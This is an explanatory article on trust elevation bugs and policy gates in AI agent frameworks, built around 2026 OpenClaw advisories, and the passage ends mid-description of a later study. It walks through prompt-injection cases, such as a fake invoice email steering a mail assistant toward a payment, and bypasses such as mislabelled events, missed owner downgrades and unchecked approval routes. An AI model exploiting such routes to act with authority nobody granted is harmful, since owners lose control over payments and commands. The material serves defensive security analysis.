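# Trust elevation bugs and policy gates in AI agent frameworks

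## What an agent framework is and where permission is decided

An AI agent is a program that lets a large language model choose what to do next and then does it. The model itself only takes in text and puts out text. Ordinary software around it does everything else, from fetching the mail to running a command. Most people call this software the agent framework, and some papers call it the harness. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) similarly defines agents as systems that combine language models with non-AI components to call external tools. A tool is a function that the framework offers to the model, such as searching a mailbox, and a tool call is the model's structured request to run one with given arguments.

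Because the framework carries out the model's requests, it can also refuse them, but refusing correctly has proved hard. OpenClaw is an open-source framework that connects a language model to messaging apps, a browser and the owner's command line. Researchers filed 470 security advisories against it between 31 January and 15 April 2026. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts them by component. Only 11 concern the text that the model reads, while 386 concern the central gateway, the adapters for messaging platforms and the two components that dispatch and check commands. These counts come from one project and partly reflect where researchers chose to look, but they suggest that much of the trouble lies in conventional code.

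### The path of a tool call

Suppose an assistant reads its owner's mail and can also call `send_money(recipient, amount)`. The owner types "deal with my inbox" into a chat app. The inbox contains an email from a stranger, disguised as a supplier's invoice, that asks for payment to a new account.

When the owner's message arrives, the framework works out who sent it and which conversation it belongs to. In OpenClaw, an adapter for each messaging platform does this, checks the sender against a list of permitted senders, and passes the message to the gateway. The framework then combines its standing instructions, any stored memory, the earlier conversation and the new message into one long text, which it sends to the model.

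The model responds with a tool call to read the mail. The framework runs it and appends the result, including the stranger's email, to the model's input. On the next turn the model emits a second call, `send_money`, with the new account as recipient and the invoice total as amount. The framework then has to decide whether to allow the call. The model has no direct access to the bank, so if the call is allowed, the framework makes the payment with the owner's bank credentials and reports the result to the model, which continues with the next email.

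The problem arises when the email and the owner's instruction are combined in a single text. In a conventional payment program, the invoice would sit in a data field, and nothing written in it could change which function ran next. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) draws the same contrast between ordinary distributed systems, whose sequence of calls is fixed in code, and agents, which generate theirs step by step from text that mixes instructions with outside material.

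### Three decisions about authority

Along this path the framework settles the question of authority in three places.

One is the label on incoming content, which records how far its source may direct the agent. The agent may take orders from the owner's chat message but not from the stranger's email, though the email can still be useful. Zhou and Zhang illustrate the distinction with a case about sending out a report. A trusted directory can establish which address belongs to Alice, the recipient the user has approved. If a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob, that would be a new disclosure, and the document's presence in the agent's input does not authorize it. Similarly, the assistant can learn from the invoice how much the sender wants, but the invoice cannot make the new account a permitted payee.

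Another is the identity and scope attached to the run, which is one pass of the agent through its task on someone's behalf. Security engineers call that someone the principal, which Saltzer and Schroeder define in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* as the entity to which a system grants authorizations. In the example, the principal is the owner, and the scope covers reading mail and making payments. The principal is less clear if the framework wakes the assistant whenever new mail arrives, because a stranger has then started a run that may carry the owner's identity. Scope can also widen when a system turns a permission into a credential. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, and a system that records this correctly but issues a credential with only the permission "may send mail". The mail service would accept that credential as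 valid for a message to Bob too.

The last is the policy gate, which checks a tool call before the tool runs. It receives the tool's name, its arguments, and any labels and identity information from earlier steps. If a label is wrong, the gate may apply a sound rule and still allow the payment. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw evaluated trust separately in each layer, and often at each place in the code, with no common boundary, so a repair in one layer did little against attacks that combined several layers.

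All three decisions are about what the agent is allowed to do, not what it is able to do. The agent can call `send_money` if it appears in the model's list of tools, but that doesn't mean anyone has permitted a particular call.

### Trust elevation and its neighbours

Trust elevation occurs when content, a caller or an agent gains authority that no one entitled to grant it has granted. A trust elevation bug is a fault in the framework that causes this. For example, if the framework files the stranger's email among the owner's own messages, the request to pay reaches the model as an order from its owner. A perfectly obedient model then pays, even if the email is plainly worded. The term is descriptive rather than official, and vulnerability catalogues list such bugs under headings such as incorrect authorization.

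Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads, written to make the agent follow someone other than its user. It can succeed even when the framework works as designed. The framework labels the email as outside content, runs the task as the owner, and checks the call against the owner's rules, but the email's wording still steers the model into proposing the payment. If the owner's rules allow payments without asking for approval, the payment goes through, though no label or scope has changed. Preventing this requires different rules or a model that is harder to steer, whereas a patch can fix a bug that mislabels the email.

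In ordinary privilege escalation, a user or process gains rights without going through a model, for instance by exploiting a flaw in an operating system. A stranger who broke into the payment service and made himself an administrator would not need the assistant.

Real cases can involve both prompt injection and a trust elevation bug. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) distinguishes an agent that misuses authority it properly holds from one that injected content leads to acquire or use permissions its task does not require, for example by requesting a broader scope. In the second case, injection prompts the request, but if the framework grants the broader scope without anyone's approval, it also has a trust elevation bug. That bug would exist even if the model had made the request by mistake.

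Suwansathit and colleagues go further and argue that prompt injection can make a policy irrelevant without triggering it, because the injection acts before any policy check. This seems right only when the policy would have allowed the call anyway. A gate that refuses payments to unfamiliar accounts would still block such a payment, regardless of why the model proposed it.

### The confused deputy

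Programs were using their authority for the wrong party long before language models existed. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory and gave it permission to write files there so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

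Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. Checking file names did not help, since some users might have a legitimate reason to write in that directory. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that each identify an object and authorize the holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and a user without a ticket for the billing file could not pass one on.

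*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a compact definition. Let (o, r) be a right r over an object o, let U be a user and D the deputy. A confused deputy occurs when

- (o, r) ∉ Priv(U), so the user lacks the right;
- (o, r) ∈ Priv(D), so the deputy has it;
- U sends D a request, and D exercises (o, r) as a consequence.

The invoice case fits this definition if an email counts as a request. The stranger is U, the assistant is D, and the right is payment from the owner's account. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines "confused deputy" more narrowly, requiring U to be the authenticated user who started the task. For example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salary, and an agent with administrative rights looks it up. The invoice case doesn't meet this narrower definition, since the owner started the task and may spend their own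 money. This difference affects the fix, because an agent with only the asking user's permissions would refuse the salary query but still pay the invoice.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case very close to the mail example. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, one message contains a request for payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without the read-only limit. The payment tool receives a valid credential and can authenticate its caller, but it cannot detect that the text of an email prompted the call. Unlike in the case of Hardy's compiler, the decision procedure is probabilistic and depends on its input text, the chain of authority runs through people, agents and services, and the hostile request arrives as content rather than as an explicit call.

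These differences make Hardy's remedy harder to apply to agents. The compiler's programmers knew which authority they meant to use for each file and lacked only a way to specify it. A language model that has to choose the authority bases its choice on text that the stranger helped to write. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) argues that a model cannot verify, from content that reaches it through a memory channel, whether a claim of authority in that content is genuine. The paper therefore moves enforcement outside the model. Its external monitor rejected all 750 forged, tampered, replayed or unsigned records, and removed no file outside the permitted scope in 1,350 sandbox trials. The paper presents these figures as proof that deterministic code works correctly, not as an estimate of robustness. However, deletion inside the permitted scope went ahead in 31 of 42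 confused-deputy trials.

### Least privilege and the reference monitor

The principle of least privilege limits how much a confused agent can do. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. An assistant that only summarizes mail, for example, should not hold `send_money`. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) explains that this principle matters more once a model has tools, because manipulation that used to produce wrong text now produces a wrong action, and broad or long-lived permissions make it worse.

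The fewest permissions an agent can work with depends on how it does the task. Zhou and Zhang write A(π) for the permissions that a plan π needs and G for those already granted, and propose that the agent look for an adequate plan with A(π) ⊆ G before it seeks more permissions. For example, paying a supplier at the account already on file needs less authority than paying any account an email mentions. Least privilege still has a limit, because an assistant whose job is to pay new suppliers must be able to pay new accounts, including the stranger's account.

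Each use still has to be checked. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, described a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every access by a program with a list of what its user may do. Nothing may tamper with the mechanism, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson assessed a commercial machine of the day, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system, against these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended and, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was far too big to verify.

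Agent researchers have adopted Anderson's standard almost unchanged. *Causality Laundering* (2026) puts its monitor in a separate process, as the only route between the model and the tool server, and evaluates calls with deterministic rules. *Agenra* (2026) lets the agent propose calls but not change the policy or issue approvals. An assistant that could edit its own payment rules would fail Anderson's first requirement, and one that could reach the bank by an unmonitored route, such as the browser, would fail the second. According to *Tether* (2026), many production frameworks have a second language model review proposed commands. This conflicts with the demand for smallness, because nobody can analyse a large language model completely.

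Anderson also stated the assumptions behind his concept. One of them, that every user is positively identified at all times, is awkward for agents because a paragraph in the model's input has no login. *Agenra* concedes that a trusted retrieval tool can still return text an attacker wrote, and that a monitor cannot enforce a rule its policy lacks. *Tether* observes that most agent monitors also assume a call has a known meaning and an explicit target, which is true of `send_money(recipient, amount)` but often not of a line of shell script.

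### Allow, ask and deny

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) models a gate formally as a monitor that starts in a state μ₀. For each call, a decision function takes the current state, the tool and the arguments, and returns a response and a new state. An update function changes the state after each agent step and may, for instance, withdraw a tool once the agent has read untrusted material. In the simplest version, the state is just the set of tools the agent may use. For the mail assistant, this starts as {`read_mail`, `send_money`}. If reading outside mail revokes payment, the set shrinks to {`read_mail`} as soon as the stranger's email comes in, and the gate refuses the payment, whatever led the model to request it.

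It would also refuse to pay every honest supplier who sends an invoice by email. More generally, *Kairos* (2026) states that whether an action is authorized often depends on where information came from, which a monitor can only approximate, and on intentions that nobody can specify in advance. A monitor that can only allow or block an action must therefore err towards blocking legitimate work or letting attacks through.

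Many gates therefore have a third decision, *ask*, besides *allow* and *deny*. The framework runs the call on *allow*, refuses it on *deny*, and on *ask* holds it until a person accepts or rejects it. An owner might allow payments up to a set sum to accounts already on file, deny any payment above some ceiling, and have the framework ask about new accounts. The stranger's invoice would then appear on the owner's screen with its recipient and amount. The framework has to ask before it pays because, as *Kairos* notes, an effect on an outside party becomes irreversible once the agent has sent it.

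Asking takes up the owner's attention, however. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review by a model, which gave them little transparency or control. They also cite earlier research in which people who faced too many prompts granted more than they should have. The three answers also don't settle every case. If two rules match the same payment, the order in which the gate evaluates them can decide the outcome. If no rule matches, or the owner is asleep when the question arrives, a framework that refuses the payment fails closed, and one that makes it because nobody objected fails open.

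## How outside content gets marked as trusted

The gate in the mail example can treat the stranger's email differently from the owner's instruction only if the framework has recorded where each came from. OpenClaw records this partly in the text itself. According to its documentation page *Prompt injection*, the framework puts outside text between boundary markers and adds a note that the source is external. It also removes strings that some self-hosted models read as the start of a new turn, because an email containing one could otherwise pass for a message from the framework.

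Events carry a separate label. An event is a short notice that something has happened, such as a background command finishing or an outside service sending a request. OpenClaw queues the notice. In the older version of the documentation in claw.so's *system*, the next heartbeat then adds it to the model's input as a line beginning "System:". A heartbeat is a run that the framework starts on a timer or in response to an event, without a new message from the owner.

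Each queued event can have a field named `trusted`. If the field is false, the model sees a line that begins "System (untrusted):". In the scheduled-job fault described below, the field was missing and the line began "System:", just like a notice from the framework. Suppose the mail service notifies OpenClaw of the stranger's email and includes its subject line, "Overdue invoice: pay the new account today". Without the label marking it as outside content, the subject line would look like an instruction from the framework to pay.

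How much the visible label helps depends on the model. OpenClaw cites a public contest from 2026 with 272,000 attacks on agents in 41 scenarios. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same page mentions success rates above 80% against leading defences once attackers adapt to them. None of these figures isolates the effect of a label, but they suggest that a framework shouldn't rely on the model to respect one.

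OpenClaw also uses the label in a check that doesn't rely on the model. It reserves some tools for its owner, such as those that create scheduled jobs or control the gateway, and stores for each run whether the sender counts as the owner. Some heartbeat runs start with the owner's rights even though the owner has sent nothing. OpenClaw therefore checks the events for signs of outside content and removes the run's owner status if it finds any, which the project calls the owner downgrade. After a downgrade, the mail assistant could still read the invoice and tell the owner about it. But if `send_money` were an owner-only tool, the assistant could not pay, however persuasive the email was.

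### Three OpenClaw faults of April 2026

OpenClaw can run a command in the background while the agent does other work. When the command finishes, the framework queues an event with completion text, which may include outside material, such as part of a web page that a script downloaded and printed. The downgrade check was supposed to recognize these events. OSV's *GHSA-g375-h3v6-4873* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, records that the check could miss the completion text of background commands on the local machine. When it did, the run kept more rights than it should have after taking in untrusted text. The bug first appeared in version 2026.3.31. In version 2026.4.10, OpenClaw extended the check to the formats it had missed and added tests for them.

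GitLab's earlier *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026) described the same missed downgrade, along with a labelling fault that showed background output as trusted. It listed 2026.4.8 as the fixed version, but the later advisory's affected range, from 2026.3.31 up to but not including 2026.4.10, includes that version, so the first fix seems to have been incomplete.

The next fault concerned webhooks, requests an outside service sends to report an event, such as new mail. In OpenClaw, a webhook can wake the agent. Before version 2026.4.8, according to GitLab's *GHSA-jf56-mccx-5f3f* (2026), the text of an authenticated wake request could reach the model as a trusted "System:" line. Authentication shows which service delivered the text but not who wrote it, so a genuine mail service can still deliver a fake invoice. OpenClaw now advises owners to treat webhook content as untrusted even when it comes from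 systems they control.

Correcting the displayed label didn't determine what the run was allowed to do. *GHSA-G2HM-779G-VM32* (2026), published by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, explains that the check for downgrading a run from owner rights could skip webhook wake events with untrusted content, so the run kept rights much like the owner's. The bug affected versions from 2026.4.7 until 2026.4.14 fixed it by adding wake and webhook events to the check and forcing a downgrade whenever such an event was untrusted.

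The security company Miggo examined the code of this fix and describes two changes. The function that starts a heartbeat now checks the pending events and, if any has `trusted` set to false, sets a flag that turns off owner status. The function that prepares the reply applies this flag and also searches the event text for a line beginning "System (untrusted):". The label now affects what the run may do as well as what the model sees.

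*CVE-2026-43566 Detail* (2026), in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists the weakness behind the webhook fault as "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs", which also describes the command-completion fault. In both cases, OpenClaw removed a run's owner rights only when it recognized a kind of event that should remove them, so the run kept those rights for any kind its developers had overlooked. If heartbeat runs had started without owner rights and gained them only for events known to be safe, the same oversights would have blocked some legitimate work instead.

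The last of the three faults involved scheduled jobs, which OpenClaw can run in a session isolated from the main conversation. When a webhook triggered such a job, OpenClaw could pass the job's output to the main session as an event to inform the main agent. This output could carry the webhook's text into the main session despite the isolation. According to GitLab's *GHSA-57r2-h2wj-g887* (2026), the event lacked `trusted: false` and therefore appeared as a trusted "System:" line. Version 2026.4.20 fixed this by keeping the untrusted label and passing the trust flag through the functions that deliver job output, according to CIRCL's *GHSA-57r2-h2wj-g887* (2026).

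### Why the severity scores differ

OSV's *CVE-2026-43566* (2026) rates the webhook fault critical, at 9.1 out of 10. The missed check decided whether a run kept its owner's rights, so an outsider's text could be processed with those rights. The advisory for the scheduled-job fault rates it low severity because the wrong label can strengthen prompt injection but doesn't directly bypass the gateway's authentication, the tool policy or the sandbox. In the mail example, the webhook fault would leave the run with the right to pay, while the scheduled-job fault would make the request to pay look more official.

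The low rating fits the project's general position. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that the project closes reports without action if they describe only prompt injection, with no bypass of a policy, authentication or sandbox.

However, the scores depend partly on who assigns them. The 9.1 for the webhook fault comes from VulnCheck, a security company, while GitHub's database rates the same fault as moderate. GitHub scored the command-completion fault 6.0, but OSV's *CVE-2026-43578* (2026) shows that VulnCheck gave it 9.1 too. Both used the same scoring system with different assumptions. GitHub assumed that the attacker already has some access and can tamper with data but not read it, while VulnCheck assumed that the attacker needs no access and can do both. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-37320 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) lists a score of 1.7 for the scheduled-job fault, whereas VulnCheck's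 score in OSV's *CVE-2026-44999* (2026) is 6.3.

In a related fault, OpenClaw versions before 2026.4.10 could queue outside information about a webhook, including a name an attacker had chosen, as a trusted system event. OSV's *CVE-2026-43534* (2026) describes a problem with trust labels and doesn't mention the owner downgrade, yet VulnCheck scored this fault 9.3, higher than either of the downgrade faults. The distinction between changing a run's rights and changing how text looks therefore explains the project's own ratings better than it explains VulnCheck's.

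The distinction may also be less sharp than the low rating implies. According to Miggo, the downgrade check has used the `trusted` field since 2026.4.14, but scheduled-job events lacked that field until 2026.4.20. In the versions between, these events might also have failed to trigger the downgrade. The advisory doesn't report this, and another part of the check may have caught them. By default, OpenClaw also lets the agent run commands on the host without approval, on the assumption that one trusted person operates it. With that setting, a successful prompt injection can do serious harm without any extra rights.

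### The lowest-trust rule

One rule would have prevented all three faults: derived content takes the lowest trust of any of its sources, and a source without a label counts as untrusted. Let T be 1 for the owner's content and 0 for untrusted content. If a piece of content d derives from sources s₁ to sₙ, then

T(d) = min(T(s₁), …, T(sₙ)), where T(s) = 0 if s has no label.

The sources of a model's output include everything in its input at the time, not just the document it was working on.

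Suppose the owner has written a note, "Pay Harlow Supplies £2,400 on Friday." In the email, the stranger poses as Harlow and says its bank details have changed. The owner asks for a summary of both, and the model writes, "Harlow Supplies is due £2,400 on Friday, payable to its new account." The note has T = 1 and the email has T = 0, so the summary has T = 0.

The framework can't trust any part of the summary, even though the amount and the date came from the owner, because it has only the finished sentence and can't reliably work out which words came from which source. Asking the model to sort them doesn't solve the problem, because the email may influence its answer and may already have led it to change the amount. The agent can still show the summary to the owner or use it to look up Harlow's record, but it can't treat the summary as the owner's permission to pay. For that permission,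 it can go back to the note, which still has T = 1.

The framework can also avoid mixing the sources by summarizing the note and the email in separate calls, each containing only one of them. This would produce one trusted summary and one untrusted one, at least until a model reads both and writes something new.

The part of the rule about missing labels covers the mistakes programmers are most likely to make. In the scheduled-job fault, a missing field caused a line to be marked as trusted. If the default had been untrusted, the same omission would have marked some harmless notices as untrusted and might have stopped an automation from working. That would have annoyed the owner but also given them a reason to report the fault. Wrongly marking content as trusted has no visible effect until someone exploits it.

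### How summaries, memory and queues lose the label

Suppose the framework saves the summary about Harlow to memory as plain text. A week later the owner opens a new session and types "pay whatever is due". The framework loads the stranger's claim about the new account, which now has no marker or sender and looks like one of the agent's own notes. The owner started the run, so it correctly has the owner's rights, and a gate that checks only those rights lets the payment through.

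Suwansathit and colleagues describe a similar problem with the messages that OpenClaw agents can send from one session to another. Because model providers require user and assistant turns to alternate, OpenClaw stored these messages as user turns, with nothing to distinguish them from text a person had typed. The functions that build the agent's memory also treated them as user instructions. Anyone who could influence one agent, for instance through a web page it read, could therefore put instructions into every session that agent was allowed to contact.

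The fix kept the message as a user turn but attached a record of its origin, which can be an external user, another session or the internal system. When OpenClaw rebuilds the conversation for the model, it adds a short note to any message from another session. The function that builds memory skips these messages.

For memory, this is stricter than the lowest-trust rule, which would keep the message with a low label. Elsewhere it is less informative, because the origin "another session" doesn't show what the other agent had read. A message that passes on the owner's note gets the same mark as one that passes on the stranger's email. The record has optional fields for the source session, channel and tool that could help trace a message, but it doesn't contain a trust level.

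The same issue affects a common precaution. OpenClaw recommends giving untrusted content to a reader agent that has no tools or can only read, then passing its summary to the main agent. This limits what the reader can do if an email takes control of it. But the summary is still derived from the email, so it remains untrusted under the lowest-trust rule. If the framework delivers it to the main agent without a label, the email can influence an agent that does have tools. OpenClaw also warns that using a separate session for each incoming email doesn't remove the agent's tools.

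Queued events disappear when the gateway restarts, according to OpenClaw's *System*, but anything the agent wrote to memory because of a mislabelled event would presumably remain. So installing the repaired version stops new mislabelled events but doesn't correct what the agent has already saved.

Outside text sometimes reaches the model unlabeled because no one thought it needed a label. Suwansathit and colleagues found four such cases in OpenClaw. In one, the framework put information about a Slack channel at the start of the system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions. The others involved log headers, the names of linked resources, and parts of file paths. The developers had treated this information as harmless, but even a folder name can contain a sentence that reads like an order. The rule on missing labels would cover all four cases if the framework applied it to everything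 it put in the prompt.

### Sender names that users can change

A label can also be wrong from the start if the adapter for a messaging platform misidentifies the sender. Suwansathit and colleagues count 13 advisories in which an adapter checked senders against its allowlist using a name that users could change.

Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, gives every account a permanent identifier and a display name. OpenClaw accepted a match on either one. If the owner put "alice" on the allowlist to admit the account with that identifier, any other user could get in by changing their display name to "alice". The fix removed the display name from the comparison.

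On Telegram, each account has a permanent number and may also have a username. If someone gives up a username, another person can register it. An owner who allowed @alice might therefore let in a stranger months later without changing any setting. OpenClaw's developers had considered matching by username a feature and tested that it worked. The fix reversed the test, which now passes only if OpenClaw blocks a message whose sender matches only by username.

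Since existing allowlists still contained usernames, OpenClaw also added a tool that looks up each one and replaces it with the account's number. The lookup finds only the account that currently holds the username. If a stranger has since taken over a username, the tool could make that stranger's access permanent, so owners have reason to check the results.

Suwansathit and colleagues found the same mistake in the adapters for Google Chat, Feishu, Discord, Matrix and iMessage, among others. They attribute it to developers writing each adapter separately and choosing the readable field each time, and they argue that one shared function for identifying senders would have prevented all 13 cases. This seems right if the function uses permanent identifiers. If it used display names, every platform would have the mistake, though a single repair would fix them all.

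The lowest-trust rule does not help if the adapter misidentifies an impostor as the owner, because the message then starts with T = 1 and anything derived from it alone also gets T = 1.

A message from a correctly identified sender can contain text that someone else wrote. For example, the owner might paste a stranger's email into the chat and ask what it means. The framework receives this as one message from the owner and can't reliably give the pasted part a lower trust label unless the owner marks the quotation. OpenClaw lists pasted logs and code as untrusted content, but doesn't specify how the framework would recognize them.

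### The cost of strict propagation

Applied to a whole session, the lowest-trust rule is expensive. Let Tₖ be the trust of the session after step k, and let xₖ be the content that arrives at that step. Then

Tₖ = min(Tₖ₋₁, T(xₖ)),

so the session's trust can fall but never rise. If each step has an independent 10% chance of bringing in outside text, the chance that the session is still trusted after 20 steps is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A mail assistant usually loses its trusted status as soon as it opens the inbox.

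After that, even a clear instruction from the owner may not be enough to authorize an action. Suppose the owner types "pay Harlow at the account on file" in the same session. The instruction has T = 1, but the model writes the payment call with both the instruction and the stranger's email in its input, so the call has T = 0. If payments require T = 1, the assistant can't pay anyone on its own for the rest of the session. The owner can start a new session and lose the context, or approve each payment by hand.

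Owners may also be tempted to switch the protection off. OpenClaw has settings that allow unsafe external content for webhooks, Gmail and scheduled jobs, but recommends using them only for brief, tightly limited debugging.

OpenClaw's downgrade appears to be more lenient than the strict rule. According to Miggo, the check covers pending events and the event text for the reply being prepared. A later run with no untrusted event might therefore regain owner rights, even if the stranger's text is still in the conversation history. This keeps long sessions usable, but the email could still influence the model once more tools are available.

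Another option is to keep the email out of the main session and let only a narrow result through. A separate session could read the invoice and return only the amount. Ordinary code would then check that the amount is a number below some limit. The amount is still untrusted, since the stranger chose it, but a number can't contain an instruction. This works well for invoices, but poorly when the agent needs the full text, such as when drafting a reply to a complaint.

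The owner can also raise the trust of a particular item. If the owner phones Harlow, confirms the new account number and tells the framework to accept it, the number legitimately becomes trusted. The confirmation should cover only the number, not the rest of the email. Some systems keep a separate label for each value in a tool call, so a payment to the account on file can go ahead even after the session has read the stranger's email.

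## How a caller or a second agent gains more authority than it was given

A framework that labels every email correctly can still misidentify who is making a request. Requests often pass through several programs before a tool runs, some of which have more rights than the sender. If one of these programs forwards a request under its own name, the framework checks that program's rights instead of the sender's.

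### Scopes and owner-only tools

Each program that connects to OpenClaw's gateway, such as a web chat page, presents an access token with certain scopes, which are named permissions. A program with `operator.write` can send messages to the agent. It needs `operator.approvals` or the broader `operator.admin` to accept or refuse a command that OpenClaw is holding for approval.

Suppose the owner of the mail assistant sets up a chat page for a bookkeeper and gives the page a token with only `operator.write`. The bookkeeper can ask the assistant which invoices are due or ask it to run a command on the owner's computer. If the command needs approval, the bookkeeper's page should not be able to grant that approval.

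The agent should be able to use the owner-only tools, `cron` (for scheduled jobs), `gateway` and `whatsapp_login`, only on the owner's behalf. The bookkeeper's messages also start agent runs, and these tools should be unavailable in those runs.

OpenClaw also decides separately who may use chat commands, which are typed instructions that the framework carries out itself. Its code sometimes checked the wrong permission. For example, the documentation reserves the `/send` command for the owner, but according to GitHub, the code checked only whether the sender could use chat commands in general.

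### Approving commands through chat

CVE-2026-28473 let a program approve commands in OpenClaw without the `operator.approvals` scope. The gateway method that resolves approvals required this scope when a program called it directly. But users could also approve a command by typing `/approve` in the chat. GitHub's *OpenClaw authorization bypass* (2026) explains that the code behind this chat command called the same method through a privileged client inside the gateway. The call therefore succeeded even if the sender lacked the scope.

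The bookkeeper could therefore approve a command that they had asked the assistant to run. This wouldn't require a stolen token or a misled model, because ordinary code forwarded the approval. The case is closer to Hardy's compiler than the invoice example is. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* defines a confused deputy more narrowly, but the case also fits that definition if we treat the internal client as the agent, because the bookkeeper is an authenticated user.

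OpenClaw fixed the fault in version 2026.2.2. A gateway client that uses the chat command must now have `operator.approvals` or `operator.admin` itself. For owners who couldn't upgrade, GitHub suggested turning off text commands or withholding write-only tokens from untrusted clients. The fault matters mainly when different clients have different scopes, so owners who use OpenClaw alone faced less risk. VulnCheck first scored the fault as if an attacker needed no access, then revised the score a day later (NVD, 2026). The revised score seems right, because the attacker needs a valid token.

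The repair covered approvals from gateway clients, but similar faults turned up on other routes:

- GitLab's *Discord text /approve bypasses channels.discord.execApprovals.approvers* (2026) reports that approvals typed in Discord ignored the owner's list of permitted approvers.
- In GitLab's *OpenClaw Gateway operator.write can reach admin-only session reset via chat.send /reset* (2026), a client with only the write scope could use a chat command to reset a session, which normally requires admin rights.
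- A web address for ending sessions treated any request with a valid token as eligible for admin rights, according to GitHub's *Gateway HTTP /sessions/:sessionKey/kill Reaches Admin Kill Path Without Caller Scope Binding* (2026).

In each case the framework had a rule about who could perform the action, and one route to the action didn't apply it.

### Reaching owner-only tools through an agent run

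An agent can have more privileges than the person messaging it. In GHSA-2hm8-rqrm-xfjq, someone who could message the agent privately, but wasn't its owner, could reach owner-only gateway actions through a particular kind of tool call. GitHub's *OpenClaw's owner-only gateway tool access checks were incomplete* (2026) gives two causes. Some gateway calls used broad default scopes instead of the smallest scope the method needed. The owner check also depended on the tool's name, with separate checks scattered through the code.

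A check based on names works only if programmers repeat it everywhere the framework can run the tool. If they add a new route and forget the check, the tool becomes available to more people without any visible failure.

Version 2026.2.19 moved the restriction into the tool's metadata. Shared code now reads an owner-only flag from this metadata, so individual tools no longer need their own checks. The developers also put the scope for each gateway method in one table and added tests that check that every exposed core method has an entry. If a programmer adds a method without choosing a scope, a test should now fail instead of the method getting a broad default.

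This didn't close every route. GHSA-jr6x-2q95-fh2g affected versions up to 2026.2.26, a week's worth of releases later. In GitHub's *OpenClaw's authorization mismatch allowed write-scope agent runs to reach owner-only tools* (2026), a caller with `operator.write` could use `gateway` and `cron` by starting an agent run. The bookkeeper, for instance, could ask the assistant to schedule a job, and the assistant would have the tool to do it. The model could behave as intended, since it would be following a direct request from an authenticated user. Version 2026.3.1 fixed the fault by applying the owner restriction consistently during runs and tightening the tools' scopes.

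That same version still had a gap in how it handled voice. OpenClaw can transcribe speech from a Discord voice channel and treat it as a message to the agent. According to Mondoo, a security company, the code for this didn't set the field that records whether the speaker is the owner, and the function that started the run defaulted to treating them as the owner. The shared restriction on owner-only tools relied on that field, so anyone else in the voice channel might have been able to use them. As with missing trust labels, it would have been safer to treat the speaker as a non-owner when the field was empty, which would at worst have inconvenienced the owner.

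### What 470 advisories show

Suwansathit and colleagues assigned all 470 advisories in OpenClaw's security record to ten components, then examined selected code changes to find out why the faults had occurred. The advisories came in three waves of 73, 150 and 247. The table compares the full set with an earlier snapshot from February.

| Component | February | April | Share in April |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
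| Gateway | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Messaging channels | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container sandbox | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Model context | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host, model provider and communication between agents | 0 | 6 | 1.3% |
| Total | 190 | 470 | 100% |

The gateway also had the most serious faults, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high. This fits its role, since nearly every other component relies on it to identify callers. But the table groups faults by where they occurred, so it doesn't show how many let someone gain authority. A gateway advisory might instead concern a leaked token or a script injected into a web page.

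Suwansathit and colleagues' main finding is that OpenClaw enforced trust separately at each call site, meaning each place where one part of the code calls another. They illustrate this with three faults. The first two let a caller choose which gateway address to contact, and in one of them a tool call could send the gateway's access token to a stranger's server. The third let any operator who could run commands also change the rules for which commands needed approval. Someone who could influence the agent's tool calls might therefore obtain a token, loosen the rules and run commands on the owner's computer.

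The repairs limited the gateway address to known locations and prevented the route for running commands from being used to change the approval rules. Each original assumption was reasonable if everyone involved could be trusted, and no single check covered the whole sequence. The paper recommends that requests carry their origin from one component to the next, and that one policy decide whether that origin may perform the action. CVE-2026-28473 supports this recommendation, because the approval method would have needed that information to refuse the bookkeeper.

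The evidence for a common cause is weaker than the number 470 suggests, because much of the detailed analysis still uses the February snapshot. The analysis of messaging channels, for example, discusses only 35 of the eventual 119 advisories. The later faults in `/reset` and Discord approvals fit the same pattern, but nobody has shown how much of the full set does.

A later study, *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026), used reports from users and developers instead of advisories. Two language models filtered more than 25,000 Reddit posts, and people reviewed the 1,218 that both models had selected. This left 162 posts, and the study added 180 issues from OpenClaw's GitHub repository. Annotators labelled the weaknesses in each report using a standard catalogue, which gave 521 labels of 59 types.

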